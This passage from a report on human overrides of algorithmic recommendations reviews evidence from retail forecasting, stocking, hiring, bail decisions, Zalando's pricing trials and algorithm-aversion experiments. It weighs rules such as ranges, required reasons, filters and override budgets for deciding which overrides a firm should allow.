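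The retailer's forecasters often entered the amount of stock they wanted to hold instead of the sales they expected. If the software forecast sales of 500, they might enter 550, because 550 units would be enough for all but the most extreme demand. They called these numbers forecasts, and the researchers scored them as forecasts. By that measure, when the forecasters raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%, and 83% of the increases were too large or in the wrong direction. A firm can avoid this problem by asking employees for both the sales they expect and the stock they want to hold, and scoring each number against its own purpose.

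In the same data, repeating the previous week's sales gave a more accurate forecast for the retailer's products than either the software or the staff did. Override value compares employees with the firm's existing system, so a high value may only mean that the system is poor. Firms can check for this with little effort by scoring a naive forecast of this kind alongside the other two.

### From forecast accuracy to stock and profit

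A more accurate forecast doesn't always earn more money. Being ten cases short may cost far more than having ten left over, and some forecast errors are too small to change the order. *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels* (Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim, 2016) therefore looked directly at stock decisions in the European spare-parts operation of an electronics manufacturer, using demand data from 2009 to 2011. For each part, the company's software set an order-up-to (OUT) level, the amount of stock that each new order should restore. Four logistics employees could change that level.

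The researchers simulated the stock of 407 parts using the levels staff had chosen and then the software's levels, each under two versions of the ordering rule. The *fill rate* is the share of demand that the company could meet straight from stock.

| Parts and ordering rule | Effect of staff's changes on money tied up in stock | Fill rate, software → staff |
|---|---|---|
| A items, first rule | −0.6% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
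| A items, second rule | −3.2% | 94.8% → 93.0% |
| B items, first rule | +1.0% | 96.2% → 96.5% |
| B items, second rule | +0.1% | 89.1% → 89.3% |

(The company sorted parts into A and B items by price and by how often customers needed them.)

Syntetos and colleagues' conclusion that human intervention offers a small advantage is generous. They had no figures for the cost of running out of stock, so they said they could call a result an improvement only if stock fell without hurting service, or service improved without extra stock. Only one of the four rows meets this test, with a saving of 0.6%. In the other three, staff slightly raised both stock and service or slightly lowered both, which may or may not have been worth it.

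Reductions again did better than increases. But large changes did worst here, the opposite of the result for forecasts, so a firm shouldn't apply a rule about size from one kind of decision to another. Results were best for parts where staff had given a reason for at least three-quarters of their changes. Writing down a reason may make people think harder, or they may find it easier to give reasons for parts they understand. The reasons weren't always sound. Staff often wrote that demand was rising or falling, but the previous 24 weeks of demand showed that they had misread the trend for 21% of the changes to A items and 24% of those to B items.

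*Predictive Analytics* (2023), from the accountancy bodies AICPA & CIMA, introduces a newer study of a large American car-parts retailer, where head-office analysts could override a central model's recommendations about which products each shop should stock. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, overrides improved stocking when the analysts anticipated changes in a product's chance of selling better than the model did. The analysts had no explicit indicator of how well the model was performing.

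A research summary that appears to describe the same study, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, says that overrides helped when the model had little sales history or conditions were very uncertain. They could do harm when analysts were responding to pressure from colleagues or to badly designed incentives. A firm can look for both patterns in its own log if it also records the length of each product's sales history and who, if anyone, asked for the change.

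The most direct evidence on profit comes from *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a field experiment at a chain selling spare parts. Letting merchants adjust the forecasts used by an ordering algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone.

### Comparing managers who override more or less

Hiring decisions are harder to score than forecasts because a firm can't observe the work of people it didn't hire. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) dealt with this problem by comparing managers. They studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms had introduced an online test whose algorithm rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). Managers saw the ratings but could hire whoever they liked.

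The researchers measured success by how long workers stayed. Turnover was expensive because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. The test seems to have helped, since new hires stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced it.

To measure how often a manager went against the test, the researchers counted, for each applicant she hired, the applicants with a better rating whom she turned down that month (green is best, then yellow, then red). They then divided the total by the largest count possible with those applicants and that number of jobs. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and she hires one green and one yellow. She turned down two greens with a better rating than the yellow she hired, so the count is 2. If she had hired both yellows, each would have been chosen over three greens, for a count of 6. Her exception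 rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The division matters because a manager with few green applicants has to hire some yellows however closely she follows the test.

The paper's 2017 revision covers nearly 266,000 hires made by 445 managers, including 91,000 hires made after the test was introduced. The average exception rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with hires staying 6% less time in the job. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have had hires at least as good as other managers' hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

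The comparison depends on managers with high and low exception rates having similar applicants, but the data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would seem to have ignored them. The researchers checked this by looking only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when it is less likely that every green applicant had refused, and the result held.

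The study also examined whether managers had accepted shorter stays in return for better workers. Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of the hires, was no higher under managers who made more exceptions to the algorithm's recommendations.

A more direct test used applicants whom a manager passed over but who were hired later. Greens in this group stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. An earlier version of the study reported a gap of about 8%, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. The evidence is stronger for reds, since passed-over greens and yellows stayed 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the reds hired ahead of them. But the applicants hired later aren't a random sample of those passed over and may have been the best of them.

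Even if all the assumptions hold, this method doesn't give the firm an override value. If one manager makes ten exceptions, all good, and another makes ten good ones and twenty bad ones, the second has worse hires on average, which is the pattern Hoffman and colleagues found. Yet a ban on exceptions would prevent twenty good decisions along with the twenty bad ones. The result supports a closer look at managers who make many exceptions, but it doesn't establish that the typical exception is a mistake.

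### Using cases that employees receive by chance

Bail judges face the same problem as recruiters. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) develops a way to measure such overrides that firms can also use. The paper studies a large city on the American east coast where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm is a simple points system that uses facts such as age and previous convictions.

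In a draft from December 2022, Angelova and colleagues analyse 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct, so overrides can be measured against a single goal.

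A strict judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky may still override it because she wants to release fewer people. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so their behaviour is unknown. Assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant leads nowhere, because the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could then be anything from 0% to 98%. The rota for hearings offers a way out. Which judge a defendant gets depends on the shift, and within a shift it is close to chance, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. The calculation has three steps:

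1. Take all defendants below a given risk score. For each judge, work out what share of them she released and how many of those released went on to misconduct.
2. Plot misconduct against the share released, with one point per judge, and fit a line.
3. Extend the line to where a judge would release everyone in the group. Its height there estimates misconduct for the whole group, including the people who were in fact detained.

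The line reaches 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, who make up a little over 80% of the total. A judge who releases the same share of her defendants does better than the algorithm if fewer than 13.8% of those released commit misconduct, and worse if more do. The researchers repeat the steps for other scores to cover every judge's release rate.

The draft estimates that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The draft also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This last estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 points for the 90% estimate.

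The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so ranking judges by override rate, roughly as Hoffman and colleagues ranked managers, would not have identified them. Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in how judges use private information. The weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of an unrelated person arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The better judges largely ignored such events. The researchers describe this part of their evidence as suggestive.

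A business could use the method where employees get their cases from a queue, as with insurance claims or small loans. It would need a lot of staff and a lot of cases (the researchers dropped judges with fewer than 100), some employees lenient enough that the line doesn't have to be extrapolated far, and one goal that everybody shares. It would also need supervisors not to reassign cases. At the Peruvian agency, managers gave the complex cases to experienced analysts, which can leave the best analysts with the worst results.

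### Randomised blocking

When none of these comparisons is available, a firm can create its own by blocking, say, one in five overrides at random. If the pricing manager enters €25 when the algorithm recommends €20, a random draw decides which price customers see. The firm records the price she proposed, the price customers saw and the result of the draw.

She has still chosen which recommendations to override, but chance alone has decided which of her overrides go ahead. The cancelled ones therefore show, on average, what the others would have earned at the recommended price:

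average override value = average result of overrides that went ahead − average result of overrides the draw cancelled

If products in the first group earn €210 a week on average and those in the second earn €200, her overrides are worth about €10 each per week. The firm doesn't need to model demand or assume that different managers face similar products. It can also calculate this difference separately for increases and reductions, or for each manager, if it has enough cases.

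The difficulty with blocking overrides is getting enough cases. Overrides of the chain's orders lost €1.50 on average. If profit on an overridden line has a standard deviation of €40, the chain would need about 11,400 proposed overrides to detect that loss at two standard errors, even if it blocked half of them. At 120 overrides per 1,000 lines, that means about 95,000 order lines. If it blocked only one in five, it would need about 17,800 proposed overrides. Scoring came close to that precision with 120 overrides because it compares both quantities on the same line, which cancels out most of the variation in profit. Blocking makes sense for prices and other decisions where the firm can't calculate what the recommendation would have earned.

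The test also costs money if the overrides are good. Cancelling 200 overrides worth €10 each loses the firm about €2,000. That is reasonable for finding out whether to keep allowing thousands more, but head office should explain the reason for the test to staff before they notice that some of their prices haven't changed.

The main threat to the result is that managers may change their behaviour in response to the blocking. A manager who knows that one override in five will be blocked may propose fewer because they no longer seem worth the trouble, or enter €30 in the hope of settling at €25. She may also get around a block, for example by giving a discount at the till. The firm should still count that product as blocked, because otherwise her choice, rather than the random draw, would decide its group. The comparison then measures the value of the override system as people use it, including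 their workarounds.

Blocking one override can also affect other decisions. If the draw keeps one brand of coffee at the recommended €20 while an employee raises the brand beside it to €25, customers may switch to the cheaper brand, and its sales will overstate what the recommended price would earn if it applied to both. When employees override order quantities, stock left over after a blocked override changes what the software recommends the next week. Drawing lots for whole product groups or whole weeks reduces these effects, but the result is less precise because there are fewer separate draws.

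Some overrides should be exempt from the draw. For example, the firm should always let an employee stop a price of 1p or cancel an order for a product it has just recalled. It has to define these exemptions before the test starts and mark the exempt overrides in the log. The test's average will not include these overrides, which may be the most valuable ones staff make.

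## Deciding which overrides to allow

In the invented chain's month, 70 overrides gained €420 and 50 lost €600, for a net loss of €180. Head office could forbid all overrides, which would avoid the €600 loss but also give up the €420 gain. A better rule would stop more of the harmful overrides than of the useful ones. Head office has at least eight rules to choose from, and it can combine them.

| Rule | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
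|---|---|---|
| Free override | The software is simple and single mistakes are cheap | Harmful overrides go through as easily as useful ones |
| Changes within a range | Very large mistakes are the main danger | It also shrinks large changes that staff have good reason to make |
| Required reason | The firm wants to learn why staff disagree with the software | Staff may enter whatever is quickest |
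| Second approval | Overrides are few and each involves a lot of money | The approver may lack the time or knowledge to judge them |
| Limited number | Staff make many trivial changes | An employee may have no overrides left when she needs one |
| Blocking overrides predicted to do harm | The firm can tell in advance which overrides tend to fail | The prediction may miss what only the employee knows |
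| Rights based on track record | Each employee makes enough overrides to measure | A short record mostly reflects luck |
| Staff input without the final say | Staff know useful facts, but the software is better at turning them into a decision | Staff can't correct a bad result themselves |

Under any of these rules, staff should be able to stop an obvious error, such as a price of 1p. The law also limits how far a firm can remove human judgment from some decisions about people.

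### Free overrides, ranges and reasons

Letting employees override any recommendation is the easiest rule to run, and it may be enough when the software is basic. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced order recommendations in some shops but not others. The software used only a moving average, and managers could override it. Service levels, which measure how reliably a shop has goods in stock, rose by 2.9% without extra inventory, and managers spent 36.5% less time a day on ordering. Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the software recommended, because they expected increases in demand that it had not yet detected.

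Li and colleagues conclude that managers' discretion complements a simple algorithm, but they compared shops with and without the system, which doesn't isolate the effect of the overrides. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, an earlier abstract that appears to describe the same research, reported that managers complied least when the algorithm was most precise, and complied more when it was imprecise and their own judgment would have been most valuable. If that is right, managers who can override freely tend to override the wrong orders.

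Staff may also take a long time to start using a new right to override. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices, they didn't start doing so for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. A two-week trial would have ended before managers set any prices.

A firm can limit the damage from any one override by setting a range within which employees may change the recommendation. *Effectiveness of Price Delegation* describes a common version, in which salespeople decide the final price within certain bounds. If the store manager who raised her water order from 40 cases to 60 had been limited to a 10% change, she would have ordered 44 and earned €132. That is €12 more than the recommendation would have earned, whereas her order of 60 earned €52 more. The same limit would have reduced a foolish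 order of 90 to 44. Fildes and colleagues and Syntetos and colleagues found opposite results for large changes, so whether a range helps overall depends on how good the firm's own large overrides are.

Requiring employees to give a reason stops few overrides by itself, but it becomes useful once the firm compares the reasons with the results. If overrides marked "local event" make money and those marked "demand is rising" lose it, head office can keep allowing the first kind and ask for more evidence before accepting the second.

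### New car parts and little-known borrowers

The type of case is the simplest predictor of which overrides will do harm. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) shows how much the type of case can matter, using a trial at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software used local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history to flag underperforming products for removal from particular stores. Its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations and kept the products.

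George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the retailer's 12-month trial, which covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer carried out the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Stock in this trade turns over only about once a year, so a trial of a few weeks would have recorded very few sales per product.

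Stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. The abstract of Kesavan and Kushwaha's working paper refers to the profitability of the software's decisions, so the figure may apply only to the flagged products, not everything the stores sold. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which were new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

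The likely reason is that new parts have little sales history for the software to use, while buyers can ask their suppliers. Dealerships handle replacement parts while a car is under warranty and buy them from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers see early which parts are selling. Kesavan and Kushwaha's interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often discuss this. The trial didn't vary what buyers knew, so it doesn't prove the explanation. Still, it supports a simple rule that buyers may override the software for new products but should follow it for the rest. The retailer would need to test that rule separately, and again if the software got better at forecasting new products.

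*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) provides similar evidence from an experiment with 428 trade creditors, companies that let business customers pay later. The creditors used a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit line. The researchers randomly gave half of the creditors a slider for adjusting the recommended line. Creditors without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with software.

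The slider increased departures from the recommended credit lines by 18% relative to the control group. Creditors who had the slider later had customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. The improvement came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other borrowers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference.

Another exception arose when creditors faced strong competition for a customer. In those cases, creditors with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won larger sales orders. A model trained only to predict late payment would count these overrides as mistakes, but the creditors may have thought the sales were worth the risk. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

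In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender whose loan officers decide on small-business loans after seeing an AI recommendation. The lender had relied on officers alone until 2020 and then on AI alone until mid-2023, when it brought the officers back, according to a presentation of the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Officers added more profit when they used more *soft information*, such as an impression of the owner that is hard to record as data. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. This evidence is weaker than the slider experiment because it comes from the lender's ordinary records.

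A loan's complexity is a reason for discretion only if the loan officer knows something about the case that the model doesn't. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had default rates 6.8% lower. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones.

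### Zalando's two trials

Zalando, the online fashion retailer, has tested blocking on a much larger scale, in two experiments reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts, from 0% to 70%, and chooses one. Its price takes effect unless a category manager, who specialises in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, overrides it. The manager can only lower the price and has to choose one discount for all countries. Overridden prices made up about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit.

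Zalando already required a second approval for overrides, from each country's pricing manager. But these managers checked only whether the overall level of discounts fitted the country's targets. They approved or rejected overrides in batches that could contain thousands of products, without looking at individual prices. This kind of check can keep a country within its discount budget, but it can't distinguish good markdowns from bad ones.

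The researchers used the software's predictions to rank the category managers' proposed overrides by how the profit margin at the manager's price would compare with the margin at the algorithm's price. To limit the risk to the business, they began with a pilot that included only the worse-ranked half. It covered 124,923 product-country pairs (one product in one country) across 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Zalando blocked all the overrides in a randomly chosen half of its product groups and handled the rest as usual. Each group contained products that customers might swap for one another, which limited switching between groups with blocked overrides and the other groups. The category managers didn't know about the pilot, so they had no reason to change what they proposed.

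Blocking raised prices by roughly a third. Unit sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%.

The main trial ran for 13 days and covered the whole product range in eight countries, about five million product-country pairs. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its ranking. The researchers then split the products with overrides into a worse-ranked and a better-ranked half. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

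| What Zalando blocked | Products measured | Effect on profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse-ranked overrides (pilot) | Those with overrides | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| All overrides (main trial) | Whole range | −4% | −9% to +2% |
| All overrides (main trial) | Those with overrides | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| All overrides (main trial) | Worse-ranked half | +11% | −9% to +30% |
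| All overrides (main trial) | Better-ranked half | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking all overrides had no significant effect on profit, but blocking the better half cut profit on those items by about a third. Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should block the overrides its software predicts will do badly and allow the rest.

The 237% figure is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers divided the change in profit by the absolute size of the profit the products would have made with the overrides in place. A rise of 237% could therefore mean going from a profit of €100 to one of €337, or from a loss of €100 to a profit of €137. The paper gives no profits in euros and doesn't say whether the starting figure was a profit or a loss. It does show that when the researchers split the pilot's products by ranking, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss. These partly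 cancel out, which makes the base small and the percentage large. The estimated gain was 477% for the better-ranked half and 144% for the worse-ranked half, even though the better-ranked half's gain was 58% smaller in money.

The main trial also failed to reproduce the result. Its worse-ranked half contained the same kind of override as the pilot, but blocking raised profit there by only 11%, and the true effect may be zero. Huelden and colleagues point to the smaller sample, but the confidence interval reaches only 30%. The trials also covered different countries and weeks and used different bases for their percentages. They are better evidence that the ranking separates good overrides from bad ones than of how much Zalando would earn by blocking the bad ones.

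Neither trial lasted long enough to show the later cost of unsold stock. All the overrides were discounts, which category managers often propose to clear products they think are overstocked. Blocking a discount immediately raises the margin on each item sold, but the unsold items may need a much deeper discount at the end of the season. In the pilot, the number of items sold fell by almost two-thirds. The trials therefore probably make blocking look better than it is. This weakens the case for blocking the worse-ranked overrides but strengthens the case for allowing the better-ranked ones, because blocking those lost money within two weeks.

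Three of the four authors worked for Zalando, and outsiders can't check the profit data. But it isn't clear which findings would have served the company's interest, since the main trial didn't make its pricing algorithm look especially good.

### How good a filter has to be

The invented chain could use a similar filter. Suppose it blocks 40 of the month's 120 overrides, 30 of them harmful and 10 useful. That leaves 60 useful overrides and 20 harmful ones:

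60 × €6 − 20 × €12 = €360 − €240 = €120

The filter turns a loss of €180 into a gain of €120, although a quarter of the overrides it blocks would have helped.

A harmful override costs this chain twice as much as a useful one earns, so blocking overrides saves money whenever more than a third of those blocked are harmful. Of all the chain's overrides, 42% are harmful, so even blocking 40 at random would save €60 on average. The chain should therefore compare the filter with other simple rules, rather than just check that it saves money. Forbidding all overrides would bring the total to €0. Forbidding only increases would leave the reductions, which were worth €96. The filter earns only €24 a month more than that, which may not cover the cost of building it. Both figures come from a single month, so the chain should also check them on later orders.

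A more serious weakness is that a filter based on the software's own forecast can block the overrides that discretion is for. If the forecast is 40 cases, the filter would count an order of 60 as 20 unsold cases and a loss of €20, so it would block the manager's override on the day of the football match.

Zalando's ranking also depended on the software's predictions, yet it still picked out useful overrides. Huelden and colleagues think this is because the pricing algorithm has safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Category managers can exceed those limits, and sometimes the software's own forecast supports the bigger discount. They suggest that harmful overrides come mainly from overconfidence and from using one discount for every country. Blocking overrides made prices vary more between countries in both trials, which fits the second cause, but the researchers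 say the mechanism needs more work. If they are right, the filter is good at finding discounts that the software would have chosen with looser limits, but it may be poor at recognising information that the software lacks.

A firm can reduce this problem by having a second person review the overrides that the filter flags. The manager who ordered 60 cases could enter the match as her reason and send the order to a colleague, who would have a few doubtful orders to check instead of a batch of thousands. The firm should also let a small random share of flagged overrides go through unchecked, because otherwise it won't find out whether the filter has started blocking good ones.

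### Rationing overrides

Head office could instead give each manager a fixed number of overrides per month and let her decide where to use them. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, provide a mathematical model of how she should do that. The manager sees how much an override would gain on the current order, and uses one only if the gain is at least as large as what she could expect from saving it. If *W*(*t*, *k*) is the expected total gain from having *k* overrides with *t* orders to go, then with *t* orders left, including the current one, she should override when

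gain ≥ W(t − 1, k) − W(t − 1, k − 1).

Say she has one override left. On half of the orders, the recommendation is right and an override would gain nothing. On a quarter she could gain €2, and on the other quarter €18. On the last order, she should use the override even for €2, because it is worth nothing afterwards. With two orders left, saving it is worth ¼ × €2 + ¼ × €18 = €5, so she should use it for €18 but not for €2. With three left, saving it is worth ¾ × €5 + ¼ × €18 = €8.25.

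Now suppose that every useful override gains exactly €10. The average gain is the same, but she should use her override at the first opportunity, because waiting can't bring a bigger gain. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same amount doesn't change how often she should override. That depends on the shape of their distribution. If a few overrides are worth far more than the rest, she should wait for them.

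Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used their professional judgment, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers were less likely to send households to emergency shelters against the rule when places in transitional housing had recently become free. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Both patterns fit the idea that people ration their overrides, but staffing and intake schedules could also explain the Monday peak. The researchers present the results as descriptive.

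The model is more useful for deciding how to use a limited number of overrides than for deciding whether to limit them. In the model, no override does harm and the employee knows what each one is worth, so a limit can only reduce the total gain. A firm would impose a limit because some overrides do harm, but the limit helps only if staff give up their worst overrides first, and an overconfident manager may not know which those are. A monthly limit also encourages her to use leftover overrides on trivial changes in the last few days of the month, and Fildes and Goodwin found that small changes to forecasts often made them worse. Letting unused overrides carry over to the next month would reduce that temptation.

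Another option is to give more discretion to people whose overrides have worked. The firm should judge them by results, since override rates didn't identify the better bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. Collecting enough results can take a long time. In the invented chain, if a manager loses an average of €1.50 per override, the firm would need about 140 overrides to show, at two standard errors, that she is losing money, which would take 14 months at ten a month. A manager who loses her right to override also loses the chance to improve her record, so the firm should keep asking what she would have ordered. It can often compare her figures with actual demand without acting on them.

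### Who should hold the override

All these rules assume the firm knows whose decision it is. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, an anonymous manuscript from 2023, shows how software can make that unclear. It describes ten months of fieldwork at a large online clothing retailer it calls AlgoCo. Managers divided each quarter's purchases among teams and then among buyers. If the quarter's total was 500,000 items, for example, the men's team might get 100,000 and its denim buyer 20,000 of those, and she would also have her own targets for revenue and profit margin.

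AlgoCo's data scientists built an algorithm that recommended which styles to buy and in what quantities. They designed it for individual buyers, but by its own projections it produced better plans when it planned for a whole team at once. These team-wide plans included masculine-styled clothes for women and combinations of items that different buyers had previously handled. The study doesn't establish that they sold more. The buyers put up little resistance, probably because the data scientists left them in control of their decisions. When the researcher returned a year later, AlgoCo still hadn't resolved the tension between the algorithm and the company's division of responsibilities.

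A joint plan makes individual overrides riskier. If the plan pairs one buyer's jackets with another's jeans, replacing the jeans may leave the company with jackets that nobody wants. Measuring each buyer's overrides only against her own targets would miss this damage, because the jeans buyer could still meet all of hers. Either someone responsible for both products should approve the change, or the software should recalculate the whole plan and show both buyers the result.

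Zalando had divided its decisions differently but had a similar problem. The category manager set one discount for every country, and the pricing manager didn't look at individual products, so neither was well placed to judge what a particular boot should cost in a particular country.

One solution is to have employees enter what they know into the software and let it make the individual decisions. Evidence from spare-parts retailing is encouraging. Overriding the software's decisions lowered profit in Kesavan and Kushwaha's trial, while adjusting an ordering algorithm's forecasts raised it in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. These were separate experiments on different decisions, so the contrast may have other causes. George Mason University suggests a similar division of work for the retailer in Kesavan and Kushwaha's trial, with buyers choosing the products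 and the algorithm deciding which stores should stock them.

Zalando has since changed how its pricing managers steer the software. In *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (2024), Adèle Gouttes explains that the company used to enter each country's financial targets as constraints. The software had to satisfy 25 countries' targets at once for about 900,000 products, which was slow and sometimes impossible. Now the pricing manager adjusts a single number that sets the balance between immediate revenue and long-term profit, and the software chooses each discount separately. Because the number is hard to interpret by itself, managers see a chart of the predicted financial result of each setting. Gouttes says that some human input will always be necessary, partly because the data don't cover events such as a competitor's aggressive campaign.

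A single setting suits pricing managers because their targets cover a whole country, but it would not help a category manager who has noticed that one style of boot is going out of fashion. She needs a way to enter that information for the boot, so that the software can calculate a different discount for each country.

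## Getting staff to follow good recommendations

Head office can block some harmful overrides, but there would be fewer of them if staff chose to follow the software when it was right. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people accept an algorithm's advice, and the best-known ones seem to contradict each other.

### Why the experiments on trust disagree

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its five studies, participants forecast either MBA students' performance, based on their applications, or US states' rank by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw practice forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's next forecasts or to a person's, usually their own.

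Participants who had seen the model's results were less confident in it and chose it less often, even when they had watched it outperform the person. Choosing the person reduced accuracy in the airline task, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Participants also lost confidence faster in the model than in a person who made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, saw a second estimate and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same second estimate, but the researchers told one group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from other people. They measured how far each person moved towards it:

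weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when the same advice was labelled as other people's. A weight of 0.45 means moving 45% of the way from an initial guess to the advice, as when someone who guesses 150 pounds sees 170 and settles on 159.

Differences between the experiments help reconcile the two sets of results. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had. The weight experiment also compared the algorithm with advice from strangers, while most of the 2015 studies compared it with the participant's own judgment. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. National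 security experts who made forecasts for a living also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

A weight of 0.45 is also less than half. People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still give both too little weight.

On all these points, the store manager who orders bottled water is more like the people who rejected the algorithm. She has experience, the alternative is her own judgment, and she sees the software's mistakes in her stockroom every week. Head office can't hide those mistakes, but it can tell her what kinds to expect and how often, so that one bad order doesn't shock her. This seems sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

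### Offering some control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were more likely to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's. In one study, 47% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast, with little difference between a limit of 10 percentile points and a limit of 2. The adjustments tended to make the model's forecasts worse, but participants still did better overall because more of them used the model.

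A narrow range of allowed adjustments therefore looks attractive to a firm that wants its staff to use a new tool. It gives them some control, and small changes can't do much harm. The drawback is that staff can't make a large change when one is needed, as with the manager held to a 10% limit on the day of the football match.

People given wider discretion may adopt an algorithm and then ignore it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) put 300 people in charge of competing firms in a laboratory pricing game. In each round, two participants chose prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was no higher than 4. If the prices were equal, the firms shared the customers. A third of the participants had no algorithm. Another third could hand over their pricing to one for a whole game of many rounds, and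 the rest could adopt an algorithm whose recommended price they could override in every round.

The algorithm had learned to charge 4. If the rival undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then went back to 4. If both firms followed the algorithm, each would earn 120 a round, which would maximize their joint profit.

| | Full delegation | Recommendations with override |
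|---|---|---|
| Average share adopting the algorithm | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price | 2.95 | 2.21 |
| Profit per round when both firms adopted | 120 | 69 |

The right to override raised adoption by 29 percentage points, but participants overrode many of the recommendations. When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, they followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. Average prices were lower with the override, and because the two firms split 60 customers' payments, average profit was roughly 66 per participant per round, compared with 89 without it. The price gap is smaller, and only weakly significant, when the researchers weight the data by game length. A firm that measured only adoption would have judged the override a success despite the lower profit.

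Normann and colleagues describe people who accept the algorithm in principle but reject its advice when following it looks costly. They cite an earlier forecasting experiment in which people relied much less on an algorithm after seeing it make one error, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect.

The size of the loss probably doesn't carry over to most frontline decisions. The algorithm made money by keeping prices high with a competitor, at customers' expense, and one override could set off several rounds of low prices. Changing an order in an ordering tool doesn't trigger a similar penalty for the store. The experiment's broader lesson is that firms should measure whether staff follow a tool's recommendations separately from whether they use the tool.

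Another way to offer control is to let workers' own forecasts enter the model, which can also raise adherence.

### What Zara changed on the screen

Zara's managers already had plenty of control over clearance prices. In principle, they also had a reason to follow the software, because it was designed to maximise revenue and their pay rose with the revenue they generated. After the pilot's gain of almost 6%, Zara expected them to adopt the recommendations voluntarily.

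In the winter 2010 campaign, managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in the 34 countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in the 22 franchise countries. When they overrode the software, they usually set lower prices than it recommended. The software's median recommended markdown was zero, while the managers' median markdown was 19.9%.

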